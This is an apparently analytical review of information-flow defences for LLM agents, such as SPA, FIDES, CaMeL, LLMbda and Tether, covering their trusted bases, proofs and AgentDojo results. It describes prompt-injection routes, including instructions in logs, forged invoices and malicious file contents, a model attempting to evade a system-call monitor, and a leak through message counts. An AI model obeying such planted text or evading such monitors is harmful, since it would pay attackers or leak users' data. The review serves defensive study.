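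Untrusted text in the log can also reach a model that someone asks to explain what went wrong. An instruction in the fake Acme invoice never reached the planner during the run, but if the log contains the email's text, the debugging model will read the instruction, and that model may have tools. *LogJack* (2026) describes how outsiders can easily get text into ordinary cloud logs, because applications often record the exact input that caused an error.

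Kodathala hid an instruction to send out private data in the middle of a harmless log and gave five models the log at four lengths. The models tried to obey in 12 of the 20 combinations. One model refused every time, and two tried to obey at every length. The task also seems to matter. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on security logs and found it much easier to manipulate when summarising them than when classifying them or recommending a response.

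The runtime can treat its own log as another untrusted source. A debugging model with tools would then see only record numbers, labels and fixed reason codes, and would have to query a quarantined model about any stored text. Refusal reasons can also contain untrusted text. One of Kodathala's examples, `path_denied:/etc/passwd`, copies part of the refused call into the log. An attacker who could influence the path could put an instruction there, and the next model to read the log would see it. The runtime can avoid this by logging a fixed code such as `path_denied` with a reference to the stored argument.

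## What has to be trusted, and how the interpreter itself is checked

A hash chain can show whether anyone altered the record of a payment, but not whether the interpreter should have allowed the payment. That depends on the trusted computing base, the parts whose failure would break the security guarantee. Tool results and the quarantined model's answers are outside this base, because the checks are designed to work even if either is hostile. The base consists mostly of ordinary software and configuration.

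The table uses the constructed Acme example to show what one mistake in each part would do.

| Part | Its job | A possible mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Run the steps and combine the labels | It ignores the program-counter label inside a branch | Dana gets a message that depends on private mail |
| Source labels | Record how far to trust a tool's results and who may see them | The payee list counts as trusted, though outsiders can add to it | An attacker's account passes as trusted |
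| Tool policies | State which inputs each tool accepts | The payment tool accepts untrusted inputs | A faulty plan can pay the account on a forged invoice |
| Tool wrappers | Turn an approved call into a request to the real service | The wrapper sends pence to a bank that expects pounds | The user approves £420 and pays £42,000 |
| Bindings | Connect each tool's name to the code behind it | `send_payment` runs a third party's code | The call passes its checks, and that code decides where the money goes |
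| Log | Record what happened | It lists a refused message as sent | An auditor looks for the fault in the messaging service |

Any of these mistakes can occur without producing an error. Girrens and Wang list SPA's label definitions, tool policies and bindings as trusted, and note that a wrong policy can reject safe plans or admit unsafe ones. A deployer will probably hear about rejected safe plans, because users complain when an agent doesn't work, but an unsafe plan that passes looks like a success.

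A correct label can easily become false, even if nobody changes the interpreter, the policy or the plan. Suppose the deployer marks the payee list as trusted because the user maintains it. A year later, the bank makes that label false by adding a feature that saves a new payee whenever it recognises an invoice in the user's mail. An attacker sends a forged invoice, and the bank adds an "Acme" to the list with an account ending 9931. The plan looks up the saved account and gets the attacker's. The payment passes the check because the account is labelled as trusted, and the log accurately records that label.

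It is harder to say how far the planner must be trusted. Garby and colleagues argue that if a plan contains no endorsements, even a fully compromised model has no authority beyond the tool library, whose checks still apply. The checks do apply, but LLMbda treats unlabelled values as trusted and public, and SPA gives a plan's literals the trusted label of the user's request. A compromised planner could write the account ending 9931 straight into the plan, and the label check would accept it. If the planner can also endorse values, this trust extends to data that arrives later. IronCurtain also depends on a model, the one that translates the user's written policy into rules.

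The software beneath the interpreter must also be trusted. According to Sistla and colleagues, Tether's trusted base includes the operating system kernel, the system-call tracer, the temporary file system, the network proxy and the code that infers what each command did. It also includes the proof checker, compiler and runtime of Lean, the language used for Tether's policies and proofs. Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks on the kernel and escapes from the sandbox, and Girrens and Wang similarly exclude side channels below SPA's trusted base.

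### A new small language or a smaller Python

An interpreter can fail in two ways. It might let a plan reach something the designers meant to block, such as the file system, or it might run the plan correctly but give a value the wrong label.

A small language written from scratch makes the first kind of failure much less likely. SPA's interpreter has code for six kinds of step, and none of them opens a file or starts a program directly, so a plan can do those things only through a tool that the deployer installed. A reviewer can read the whole list of abilities because someone had to write each one.

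A designer can instead start with a general language such as Python and remove its dangerous abilities. Python can open files, load more code and inspect the running program, and any dangerous ability the designer overlooks stays available. Python's objects also have links to other parts of the program, so code may still reach a function after its name is removed. A later release of the language or a library can open a new route. A restricted Python interpreter is therefore a poor choice as the only barrier between hostile code and valuable data.

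SPA also has a restricted interpreter of this sort, but it runs the conversion functions that a model writes in abstract mode, not plans. It allows these functions only a fixed list of global names. Their code could be hostile, because the model that writes it has read a third party's tool description. Girrens and Wang's attacks came through tool results, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether this interpreter would contain hostile code.

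The faults that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL are labelling faults. CaMeL's plans are written in a form of Python, and its interpreter has to attach the right label for every Python feature a plan uses. As described earlier, it missed the influence of a branch that didn't run, and it treated untrusted text as trusted once a program inserted it into a string. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's rules have no formal definition apart from the Python code that implements them. This makes such faults difficult to find, because an auditor has no separate statement of what the code should do.

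LLMbda reduces the number of places where a label can get lost. Its arithmetic and text operations share one cautious rule, which gives the result every label in the input, including those on fields deep inside a record. Someone who adds an operation only has to ensure that it returns a plain value with no labels of its own. The shared rule then supplies the label, and the existing proofs still hold. Because the shared rule is imprecise and can restrict a result more than necessary, an operation that needs a less restrictive result must have its own rule in the language.

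Even a small language can contain a subtle mistake. LLMbda lets a program test whether a value's label meets a policy, and the result is itself information, so it needs a label too. An earlier calculus gave the result only the program-counter label. According to Garby and colleagues, that is sound with two labels, but not with larger sets such as the four combinations of secret and untrusted. LLMbda also adds the label named in the policy. I doubt that a test suite would have exposed this mistake, although a failed proof would have.

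Some designers use a mature language and its type checker instead of writing an interpreter. TypeGuard does this with Haskell, and TACIT does it with Scala 3. Garby and colleagues concede that established compilers make such systems much easier to audit than a home-made interpreter, though neither system has a machine-checked theorem about the complete agent.

### Barriers around the interpreter

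Any interpreter may have bugs, so designers also limit what a failure can affect. A tool in SPA can run in the agent's process or in the temporary container described earlier, where it has only an ordinary user's permissions and can exchange only JSON messages with the host.

The container protects the host from the tool's code. A malicious currency converter running inside the agent's process could potentially alter the table of values or the labels. In a container, it can still return a false exchange rate, but the rate arrives as an ordinary result with whatever label the deployer gave that tool. A payment tool needs network access, so its wrapper, which can do the most damage, must be exempt from the strictest setting.

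IronCurtain puts its main barrier around the model-written code. The agent writes TypeScript, a typed form of JavaScript, which runs in an isolated virtual machine built on the V8 engine. A trusted process outside that machine decides on each tool call. Help Net Security reports that ordinary tool servers carry out the approved calls and the results return to the agent through the trusted process.

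The code never receives the user's passwords, access tokens or environment variables, and it cannot directly access the user's files. Agents that need a fuller environment, such as the coding agent Claude Code, can run in a container and send their calls through the same process.

JavaScript is a general language, so IronCurtain faces the same difficulty as a restricted Python. It therefore decides whether to allow each tool call outside the virtual machine that runs the code. A bug that lets the code misuse JavaScript inside the virtual machine gives it no extra access, because it still has to request each tool call. A bug that lets the code escape the virtual machine is more serious, and the damage would then depend on whether the operating system keeps the code away from the trusted process and the stored passwords. Help Net Security reports no tests of the virtual machine or of the operating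 system's protections.

SPA, by contrast, keeps its interpreter and label checker in the trusted base, which is easier to justify because neither runs model-written programs in a general language. A deployer who wanted both protections could run SPA's restricted interpreter for conversion functions in its own process, with access only to the value it has to convert.

### LLMbda's theorem

A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs instead of limiting their damage, as containers do. Garby and colleagues proved that LLMbda has termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference (TIPNI). This means that changing data an observer isn't allowed to see can't change the probabilities of the results they do see, except by affecting whether the program finishes.

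The exact statement starts with an observer who may see values with labels up to *m*. Two programs are indistinguishable to this observer, written e₀ ~ₘ e₁, if they differ only inside values whose labels the observer can't see. The same symbol applies to two conversations with a model, C₀ and C₁. The notation ⟦C, e⟧ₘ stands for the probabilities of all the final results of running program *e* from conversation *C*, after grouping results that look the same to the observer. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and the missing part is the chance that the program never finishes. The property is:

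C₀ ~ₘ C₁ and e₀ ~ₘ e₁ ⇒ ⟦C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦C₁, e₁⟧ₘ

It must hold for every starting program-counter label. The symbol ⌣ means "compatible". Two sets of probabilities μ and ν are compatible if some third set ω is at least as large as both for every result and still adds up to no more than one:

μ ⌣ ν ⇔ there is an ω with μ ≤ ω, ν ≤ ω and Σω ≤ 1

In each constructed example below, a program reads the private Acme invoice and Dana sees only the public result. The smallest possible ω is the sum of each result's larger probability.

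| Program | Results if the invoice is £420 | Results if it is £600 | Sum of the larger values | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a message if the amount is under £500, and otherwise finishes without one | message: 1 | no message: 1 | 2 | no |
| Sends a message if the amount is under £500, and otherwise stops with an error | message: 1 | never finishes | 1 | yes |
| Sends "Paid" or "Done", with odds that depend on the amount | "Paid": 0.9; "Done": 0.1 | "Paid": 0.1; "Done": 0.9 | 1.8 | no |
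| Chooses "Paid" or "Done" at random, but stops before sending "Done" if the amount is £500 or more | "Paid": 0.5; "Done": 0.5 | "Paid": 0.5; never finishes: 0.5 | 1 | yes |

LLMbda's rules must prevent the two incompatible programs from producing those public results. The third program matters because language models are random. Dana might see "Paid" with either invoice, so no single run proves the amount, but the wording still gives her evidence about it.

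Garby and colleagues first tried a simpler definition, which compared only the runs that finish. It would reject the last program in the table because, among its finished runs, a £600 invoice always produces "Paid", while a £420 invoice does so half the time. But the amount's only effect is to stop some runs. Garby and colleagues took the idea of compatibility from earlier work on the mathematics of unfinished computations, then discovered that Smith and Alpízar had proposed essentially the same property in 2011.

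The proof uses an imaginary version of the interpreter that skips a computation as soon as its label becomes one the observer can't see, substitutes an empty value and carries on. This version produces each visible result at least as often as the real interpreter, since skipping a computation removes a chance to get stuck. It also gives the same probabilities for any two indistinguishable starting points, because it never reads the data that differ. Its results can therefore serve as ω in the definition.

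The theorem covers every program in the language, including those that run code from a model. It holds even if the parser mishandles hostile replies, because any code the parser outputs runs with the label of the conversation that produced it. For programs that use `endorse`, a companion theorem guarantees confidentiality but not integrity.

The imaginary interpreter alone has 76 rules, and one of the main supporting results appears after line 12,000 of its file. Few people will read all of that, and they don't need to, because Lean checks each step. The index of theorems shows that the main results rely on three axioms, all standard in Lean. Readers still need to check that the definitions match their descriptions in the prose.

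### From the theorem to a running agent

A proof about a language doesn't automatically apply to the program that implements it. LLMbda narrows this gap because its interpreter is also written in Lean, so Lean runs the same function that the theorems describe, without an unproved translation into another language. Garby and colleagues believe this is the first agent runtime of its kind.

The interpreter has to be deterministic for this to work, although the model isn't. LLMbda handles the difference with an oracle, a function that supplies the model's answers. It takes the number of the request and the conversation so far, and returns a reply. In the Acme example, it might contain these entries:

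```
oracle(0, user's request)           = the plan
oracle(1, email and the question)   = 420
```

The interpreter always produces the same result from the same oracle, program and starting conversation. A successful run also returns the list of replies it used, which a deployer could save and supply as the oracle for a replay. The interpreter also takes a step limit, called fuel, so even a program with an endless loop eventually returns control.

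A further theorem connects this deterministic function to the probabilities in TIPNI. Imagine choosing an entire oracle at random, with each reply as likely as the model would make it, and then running the interpreter. The theorem states that the probability of a given result equals the probability of choosing an oracle that leads to it:

⟦C, e⟧(result) = P(oracles for which the interpreter returns that result with enough fuel)

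In a live run, the oracle is a network request to a model provider. The proofs don't cover the code for that request and treat the oracle as an arbitrary fixed function. If a bug in this code kept sending old messages after the program had cleared the conversation, the model would read untrusted email, and the labels would wrongly indicate that it hadn't. The theorem would still hold for the interpreter, but it would do little to protect the user.

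The mathematics also assumes that a reply depends only on the conversation the program sent. A provider that remembered earlier conversations would break this assumption, because clearing the conversation in LLMbda wouldn't clear that memory. The deployer would have to turn off the provider's memory feature.

The largest assumption is about tools. Garby and colleagues model all data sources as part of the program, which they name as a limitation. Randori's eleven banking tools are LLMbda functions that take a simulated account and files and return updated versions of them. The tools' developer must still label the sources correctly and put checks at the sinks. The proofs would not cover a real bank or the wrapper that contacts it.

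Garby and colleagues defend the simulation on the grounds that the agent can't distinguish it from real effects. That seems right, but an outsider may be able to tell the difference when a run stops early. Suppose a program counts up from £0 in £1 steps. At each step, it stops with an error if the count equals the private invoice amount, and otherwise sends Dana a fixed public message. If the invoice is for £420 and the messaging tool acts immediately, Dana receives 420 messages. TIPNI permits this program because it never finishes successfully, and the theorem compares only final results. The simulation discards the messages when the run fails, but real messages would already have reached Dana, who could count them to learn the invoice amount.

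The one-bit limit on what a plan can leak by stopping therefore doesn't apply to a runtime whose tools act during the run. "Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit", a 2008 paper by Sands and three other researchers, is about this kind of guarantee. A runtime could reduce the leak by limiting the number of calls, or by holding back outgoing messages until the plan finishes. Holding back a payment is harder, because the plan may need the receipt to continue.

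### What Tether proves and what it tests

Sistla and colleagues proved how Tether's policy engine treats the 11 abstract actions it works with, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. They tested the code that works out which of these actions a real command performed, but did not prove it correct.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Adding a rule that allows an action can't cancel another rule's refusal | Lean proof |
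| No other rule can bypass a policy marked as required | Lean proof |
| The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision | Lean proof |
| A refused action leaves the labels unchanged | Lean proof |
| The benchmark policy satisfies seven safety rules, however long the run | Lean proof |
| Tether infers the right actions from a command's system calls | Random tests and simulated attacks |

The seven safety rules are about the policy used in the experiments, which itself has 24 rules and long lists of exceptions. One of the seven is that data labelled secret never enters the agent's context if the context contained no secret data at the start. Another is that an agent can't gain administrator privileges after reading sensitive or untrusted data. A language model helped write the proofs, but this doesn't weaken them because Lean rejects any invalid proof, whoever wrote it.

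The proofs depend on labels that can be wrong. The published policy initially labels a file as public and trusted if no labelling rule matches it. If a company created a new customer list and nobody wrote a rule for it, an agent could upload the list without violating any of the proved properties. The policy's default list of permitted internet hosts is a wildcard that matches every host, so the safety rule about permitted hosts restricts nothing until someone replaces the wildcard with specific hosts.

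To test the inference code, Sistla and colleagues generated random sequences of file operations whose correct abstract actions they knew. They carried out each operation by a randomly chosen method. A copy, for example, might use an ordinary copy command, a chain of programs or a direct transfer inside the kernel. Tether should produce the same decision and labels from the inferred actions as it does when given the known ones. A difference means the inference code missed an action or reported one that didn't happen.

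They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get past the monitor in ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds per task. Half of the tasks aimed to send out a protected file, and half to change one. These attacks and the random tests exposed gaps, including a failure to track files that have more than one name. As the gaps were repaired over three versions, the attack success rate fell from 40% to 0%. This is good evidence that the repairs worked, but there were only ten tasks, the same kind of test had guided the repairs, and the test excluded actions that Gemini 3.8 Flash itself judged to be outside Tether's scope.

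Tether overestimates data flows so that it is less likely to miss one. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them. It exempts unmodified files that nearly every program reads at startup. It also blocks some ways of moving data that its tracer can't follow. In the experiments, it could read encrypted web traffic only for simulated services, so a general deployment would need another component to decrypt traffic, and that component would also have to be trusted.

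Tether blocked all 344 attacks that Sistla and colleagues counted as within its scope. They had refined the shared policy by running earlier versions on benchmark traces, though they say they used no information about the attackers' goals when configuring individual tasks. They also estimate that 28% of the recorded runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other need a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. For example, if an agent allowed to edit a program inserts a harmful line, its system calls look the same as those for a useful edit.

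Sistla and colleagues don't claim noninterference, on the grounds that a monitor observes one run, whereas noninterference compares several. LLMbda also observes one run, but it achieves noninterference by stopping some runs that would have been harmless. It can do this because its interpreter observes every branch in the program. Tether observes only the system calls that a command makes, so if a script reads a secret and does nothing because of its value, no system call reveals that choice.

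## How much work gets done under these rules

A runtime that refused every tool call would let no attacks succeed, but it couldn't do tasks that need tools, such as paying an invoice. Results for these systems therefore need to show both how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. SPA, FIDES and Randori (the agent written in LLMbda) all have published results for AgentDojo's single-request tasks.

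### SPA with and without label checks

Girrens and Wang tested each of four configurations on all 97 user tasks and in 949 attacked runs. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, served as both the planner and the quarantined model.

| Tools the planner sees | Label checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed tools | off | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
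| Installed tools | on | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Invented tools (abstract mode) | off | 14.1% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Invented tools (abstract mode) | on | 6.7% | 8.9% | 0.0% |

These averages weight each suite by its number of attacked runs, so the workspace suite makes up 59% of the score but has only 41% of the tasks. When each task is counted once, SPA completed 51 of the 97 tasks without label checks and 27 with them. The net loss of 24 tasks was ten in workspace, seven in travel, six in Slack and one in banking.

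Attacks barely changed the completion rate, because SPA's planner finishes before any tool returns the attacker's text. With label checks on, SPA completed 24 fewer of the benchmark's 97 tasks, and the checks stopped the only four of 949 attacks that succeeded without them. That protection wouldn't justify the lost tasks if real attackers used only planted instructions, because a fixed plan defeats most of those by itself. The label checks matter more against forged data such as a fake invoice, but this attack doesn't test for that.

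SPA completed the task in only 53.0% of runs even with its label checks off, so those checks don't explain the failures. About 81% of runs reached execution, which means that in roughly a quarter of all runs SPA carried out a plan that didn't complete the task. Girrens and Wang attribute such failures to incomplete or incorrect plans. They report no results for an ordinary agent loop with GPT-5.4-nano, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from planning before reading any data and how much from the small model.

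In abstract mode, about 75% of runs ended because SPA couldn't match an invented tool to an installed one. Just 9–12% of runs reached execution, and none of the travel tasks succeeded.

Abstract mode gets even less work done than its low scores suggest. Five of the 16 banking tasks pass AgentDojo's checks before the agent has done anything, and these five account for all of abstract mode's 31.25% on that suite. With the paper's weighting, an agent that did nothing would score at least 4.7% overall, not far below the 6.7% in the last row. The same flaw may hide some of the work lost to the label checks in banking, because SPA can reject a plan for one of those five tasks and still get credit for it. Abstract mode's perfect security score also means little, because an agent that rarely runs a plan gives attackers few chances.

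### FIDES and the cost of hiding data

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with GPT-4o and o1, an early reasoning model. Both models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to what FIDES could do with a current one. But the experiment also tested an ordinary agent loop with the same models and policies, so the comparison can show how much hiding data and refusing calls each reduce task completion. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over five runs. The last column is the simple average of the four suites.

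| Model | Agent | Policy checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary loop | off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary loop | on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1 | Ordinary loop | off | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
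| o1 | Ordinary loop | on | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1 | FIDES | off | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| o1 | FIDES | on | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

The ordinary loop completes about half as many tasks when the checks are on, because a single untrusted result makes the whole context untrusted, and the checks then block many later calls. In the Slack suite, even channel names are untrusted. FIDES hides such results behind handles, so its context stays trusted longer.

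With GPT-4o, hiding data lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points, and the policy checks lowered it by another 11. With o1, hiding data lowered it by only 6 points, but the checks lowered it by another 17. The stronger model was better at using handles and the quarantined model, so it got further with tasks that the policies would then block. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but if it continues, policies will become the main obstacle as models improve.

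Travel tasks are an exception to FIDES's advantage over the ordinary loop. With GPT-4o and the checks on, the ordinary loop completed 73% of them and FIDES 41%. Many of these tasks use tools that are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as no private information reaches the wrong people. Hiding data in variables therefore helped little and gave GPT-4o more chances to mishandle them. The gap was much smaller with o1.

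Completion rates can overstate what a planner is able to do. Costa and colleagues also tested a simpler planner that could pass handles between tools but couldn't inspect or query the hidden values. By their classification, it should have been unable to complete any of the travel tasks, yet with GPT-4o it completed 43%. They attribute this to incomplete scoring, lucky guesses and tasks where doing nothing is the right response. In one banking task, the user asks for the price of a New Year's gift. The planner couldn't read the transactions' descriptions, but only one payment had been made on 1 January, so it guessed correctly. With o1, the same planner completed 2% of the travel tasks, probably because o1 more often followed the instruction to halt when it needed hidden data.

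FIDES also adds delay, because each question to the quarantined model takes an extra turn and the tested version could ask only one at a time. Costa and colleagues didn't try to make it efficient.

### Counting the successful injections

With GPT-4o and no policy checks, the ordinary loop allowed 160 successful injections by AgentDojo's count, of which Costa and colleagues accepted 152 after reviewing them by hand. FIDES without checks let through 21, compared with 20 for the defence that withholds unneeded tools. Hiding values in variables does not prevent an attack if the planner can open an untrusted variable and continue.

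With checks on, FIDES's designers found that no attack really succeeded against any of the planners. AgentDojo still counted three successes against FIDES, all in the Slack suite. One AgentDojo injection task counts as a success as soon as the agent requests a call that invites an outsider, even if the policy refuses the call. The designers also discounted attacks that did something the policy allows, such as creating a calendar event with no participants. These exclusions seem reasonable, but FIDES's own designers chose them, and someone with a different policy could count the permitted actions differently.

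The zero also depends on how they assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo injection task targeted it, so the labels cover every place where the benchmark puts an attack. A deployer has no such list, and an attacker could use a field that the deployer had assumed was safe.

### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

The policies affect some tasks more than others. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether an agent could choose its steps before seeing any data. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks.

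| What the task needs | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sequence of calls | 19 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 26 |
| A fixed sequence, with a quarantined model to read text | 19 | 18 | 6 | 8 | 51 |
| Steps that depend on the data | 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 20 |

They expected FIDES with an ideal model to complete every task in the first two rows under the tested policies, which is 95% of the workspace tasks, 90% of travel, 56% of banking and 57% of Slack. With o1, FIDES came within three points of those figures in banking and Slack but fell 30 points short in workspace and 22 short in travel. A better planner could therefore help a lot in workspace and travel, while large gains in banking and Slack would probably require different policies.

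FIDES could exceed the target because it can complete some data-dependent tasks, such as the password change described earlier, without breaking a policy. It may therefore match the target by completing some of these tasks while failing some of the easier ones.

Under this definition, the constructed Acme request is data-dependent, because an invoice for £420 calls for a payment and one for £600 doesn't. SPA can still express it, since its planner can write both branches in advance. The planner couldn't write every branch for "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app", because the necessary steps could be almost anything. The untrusted invoice is what blocks the Acme request in both systems.

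### Randori, CaMeL and the banking suite

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on the 16 banking tasks, where data-dependent steps are common. They ran each task three times without an attack and three times with each of nine injections. They also reran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs didn't finish, so the last column of the table counts only runs with a security result.

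| Agent | Model | Runs completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75.0%) | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 (75.0%) | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 (62.5%) | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
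| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |

CaMeL completed nearly 50% fewer runs with its checks on than with them off. Randori completed about as many runs as CaMeL did without checks, even though Randori's label checks were always on. Garby and colleagues describe this as security at "essentially no utility cost".

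That claim is too strong, because Randori's policies are looser than CaMeL's. Garby and colleagues simplified them for a proof of concept. Of the Randori tools they list, only the one that reads files marks its results as untrusted. The immediate payment tool requires a trusted recipient, but the scheduled payment tool requires only a trusted amount. If a user typed the amount of the Acme invoice and a faulty plan took the account from an untrusted file, Randori could schedule a payment to the attacker without endorsing anything.

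Randori's planner can also endorse values, and CaMeL's checks have no equivalent in this comparison. Endorsement explains only part of the difference. With MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 31 runs with endorsement and 26 without it, while CaMeL completed 18. Randori's looser policies probably account for much of the remaining gap, although the two agents also use different prompts and languages.

The runs also cover only 16 distinct tasks, so the confidence intervals around these completion rates extend roughly 19 to 27 percentage points either side. A difference described as "within confidence intervals" could therefore be large enough for users to notice. The study did not include an ordinary agent loop with the same models, so the comparison with CaMeL measures what is lost by adding checks to an agent that already plans in code, but not any loss from planning in code itself.

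The security figures look less decisive once the attacks that a fixed plan would defeat anyway are set aside. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and injection, the attack needs tool calls or file reads that wouldn't normally appear in the user's plan. For example, an instruction to send money would have little effect on a plan that only summarises transactions. In the other 47 pairs, the defence depends more on the checks. Randori's two failures are therefore better counted as two in 423 runs than two in 1,296, which is still a very low rate. Both involved the same task and the same injection.

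Like CaMeL, TypeGuard, the Haskell system mentioned earlier, completes fewer tasks when policies are enforced. Garby and colleagues report that it completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, and that CaMeL completed 7 with policies under the same conditions.

### Why the scores don't make a ranking

On the banking suite, FIDES with o1 scored 56.2% with its checks on, and Randori with GPT-5.2 scored 75.0%. The experiments differ in almost everything that affects the score, so these results don't show that Randori is the better design.

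| | SPA | FIDES | Randori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-4o and o1 | GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5 |
| Tasks | All 97 | All 97 | 16 banking tasks |
| Runs of each task without an attack | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| How labels apply to tool results | One label for each tool's whole result | Separate labels for individual fields | Only file contents listed as untrusted |
| What an immediate payment requires | Trusted inputs and a trusted decision | A trusted choice of tool | A trusted recipient |
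| Endorsement by the planner | No | No | Yes |

A lower score can come from a weaker model, a stricter policy or a worse design, and these results don't separate the three. The attack figures don't separate them either. A looser payment rule lets more legitimate tasks through, but it may also permit a fraud that the benchmark doesn't contain. Garby and colleagues call comparisons between papers "indicative only" because the suites, models, attacks and numbers of repetitions all differ.

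Comparisons within a study are more informative. SPA, CaMeL and TypeGuard each lost close to half their completed tasks when the checks were switched on. FIDES lost about a fifth, but its policies mostly ignored the labels of a call's arguments. This suggests that the strictness of the policy matters more than the mechanism that enforces it, but confirming that would require running all four systems with the same model, labels and policies.

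### What the checks can't repair

None of these checks can verify that a plan does what the user meant. Suppose the Acme planner searches for "Acme invoice", but Acme's latest email has the subject "October statement". The agent finds September's invoice and pays it a second time. The account and every label are correct, and the user may even approve the amount. Planning mistakes can also trigger needless refusals. In one Slack task, FIDES's planner fetched the list of channels although the user had already named the right one. The list was untrusted, so fetching it lowered the trust of the context.

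An agent can also repeat a false statement while carrying out every step correctly. One of AgentDojo's travel injections tells the model to recommend a particular place to the user because it is "incredibly gorgeous". Costa and colleagues don't try to block this injection, because it changes none of the agent's steps and leaks nothing private. They note that the text keeps its untrusted label, so an application could mark it on the user's screen or withhold it.

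That label may not survive outside the application. Suppose the user lets the agent send a summary of Acme's email to Dana, who handles the company's payments, and the email falsely says that Acme has changed banks. The agent sends the requested summary to the right person. Dana reads the attacker's account number in an ordinary message from a colleague and makes the payment herself. The messaging service would have to carry the label along with the text to warn her.

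Other tasks are difficult because the user wants the agent to obey untrusted text. In at least four of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill or updating the user's details. FIDES and SPA usually block the action because the file is untrusted. Randori's planner can endorse the file's contents, which lets it complete some of these tasks but also caused its two security failures. The injection replaced the file's contents with a malicious payment request, and the agent made the payment.

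A genuine bill and a forged one have the same label if they arrive in the same file, so no rule based on that label can accept one and refuse the other. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's own evaluation included a successful attack of this kind, which its designers placed outside their threat model. A deployer could ask the user to approve the exact payment. Alternatively, if the storage service can establish that the user wrote the file and nobody else has edited it, the runtime can label it as trusted. Neither option helps much with a bill from a stranger that the user cannot verify.

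### Use in products

Adoption appears to be low, though the evidence is weak. A mid-2026 SC Media article by an author at the security company Sophos says that no mainstream agent product has adopted the two-model pattern or CaMeL, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. It also says that no production-grade version of CaMeL exists. The article doesn't cite the developers' documentation for its claim about these products, which change quickly, so their status in late 2026 remains unverified. Microsoft's experimental release of FIDES lets developers build agents with information-flow checks, but it is part of a framework and isn't evidence that finished products use those checks.

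SC Media describes sandboxes, which limit the files and network addresses an agent can reach, as the most widely available protections. Many are off by default, including Claude Code's. A sandbox can stop an agent from reading the wrong files, but it doesn't prevent the agent from misusing a tool it needs for its job.

The article also recommends sealed tools, which resemble one part of a host runtime. In a sealed tool, a separate process holds the password for a service, accepts only a fixed set of parameters from the agent and makes the call itself. The author found no single project that provided all of this. For the Acme request, a sealed payment tool would keep the bank password away from the model, but it would still pay the account on the forged invoice unless there was a check on where the account number came from.
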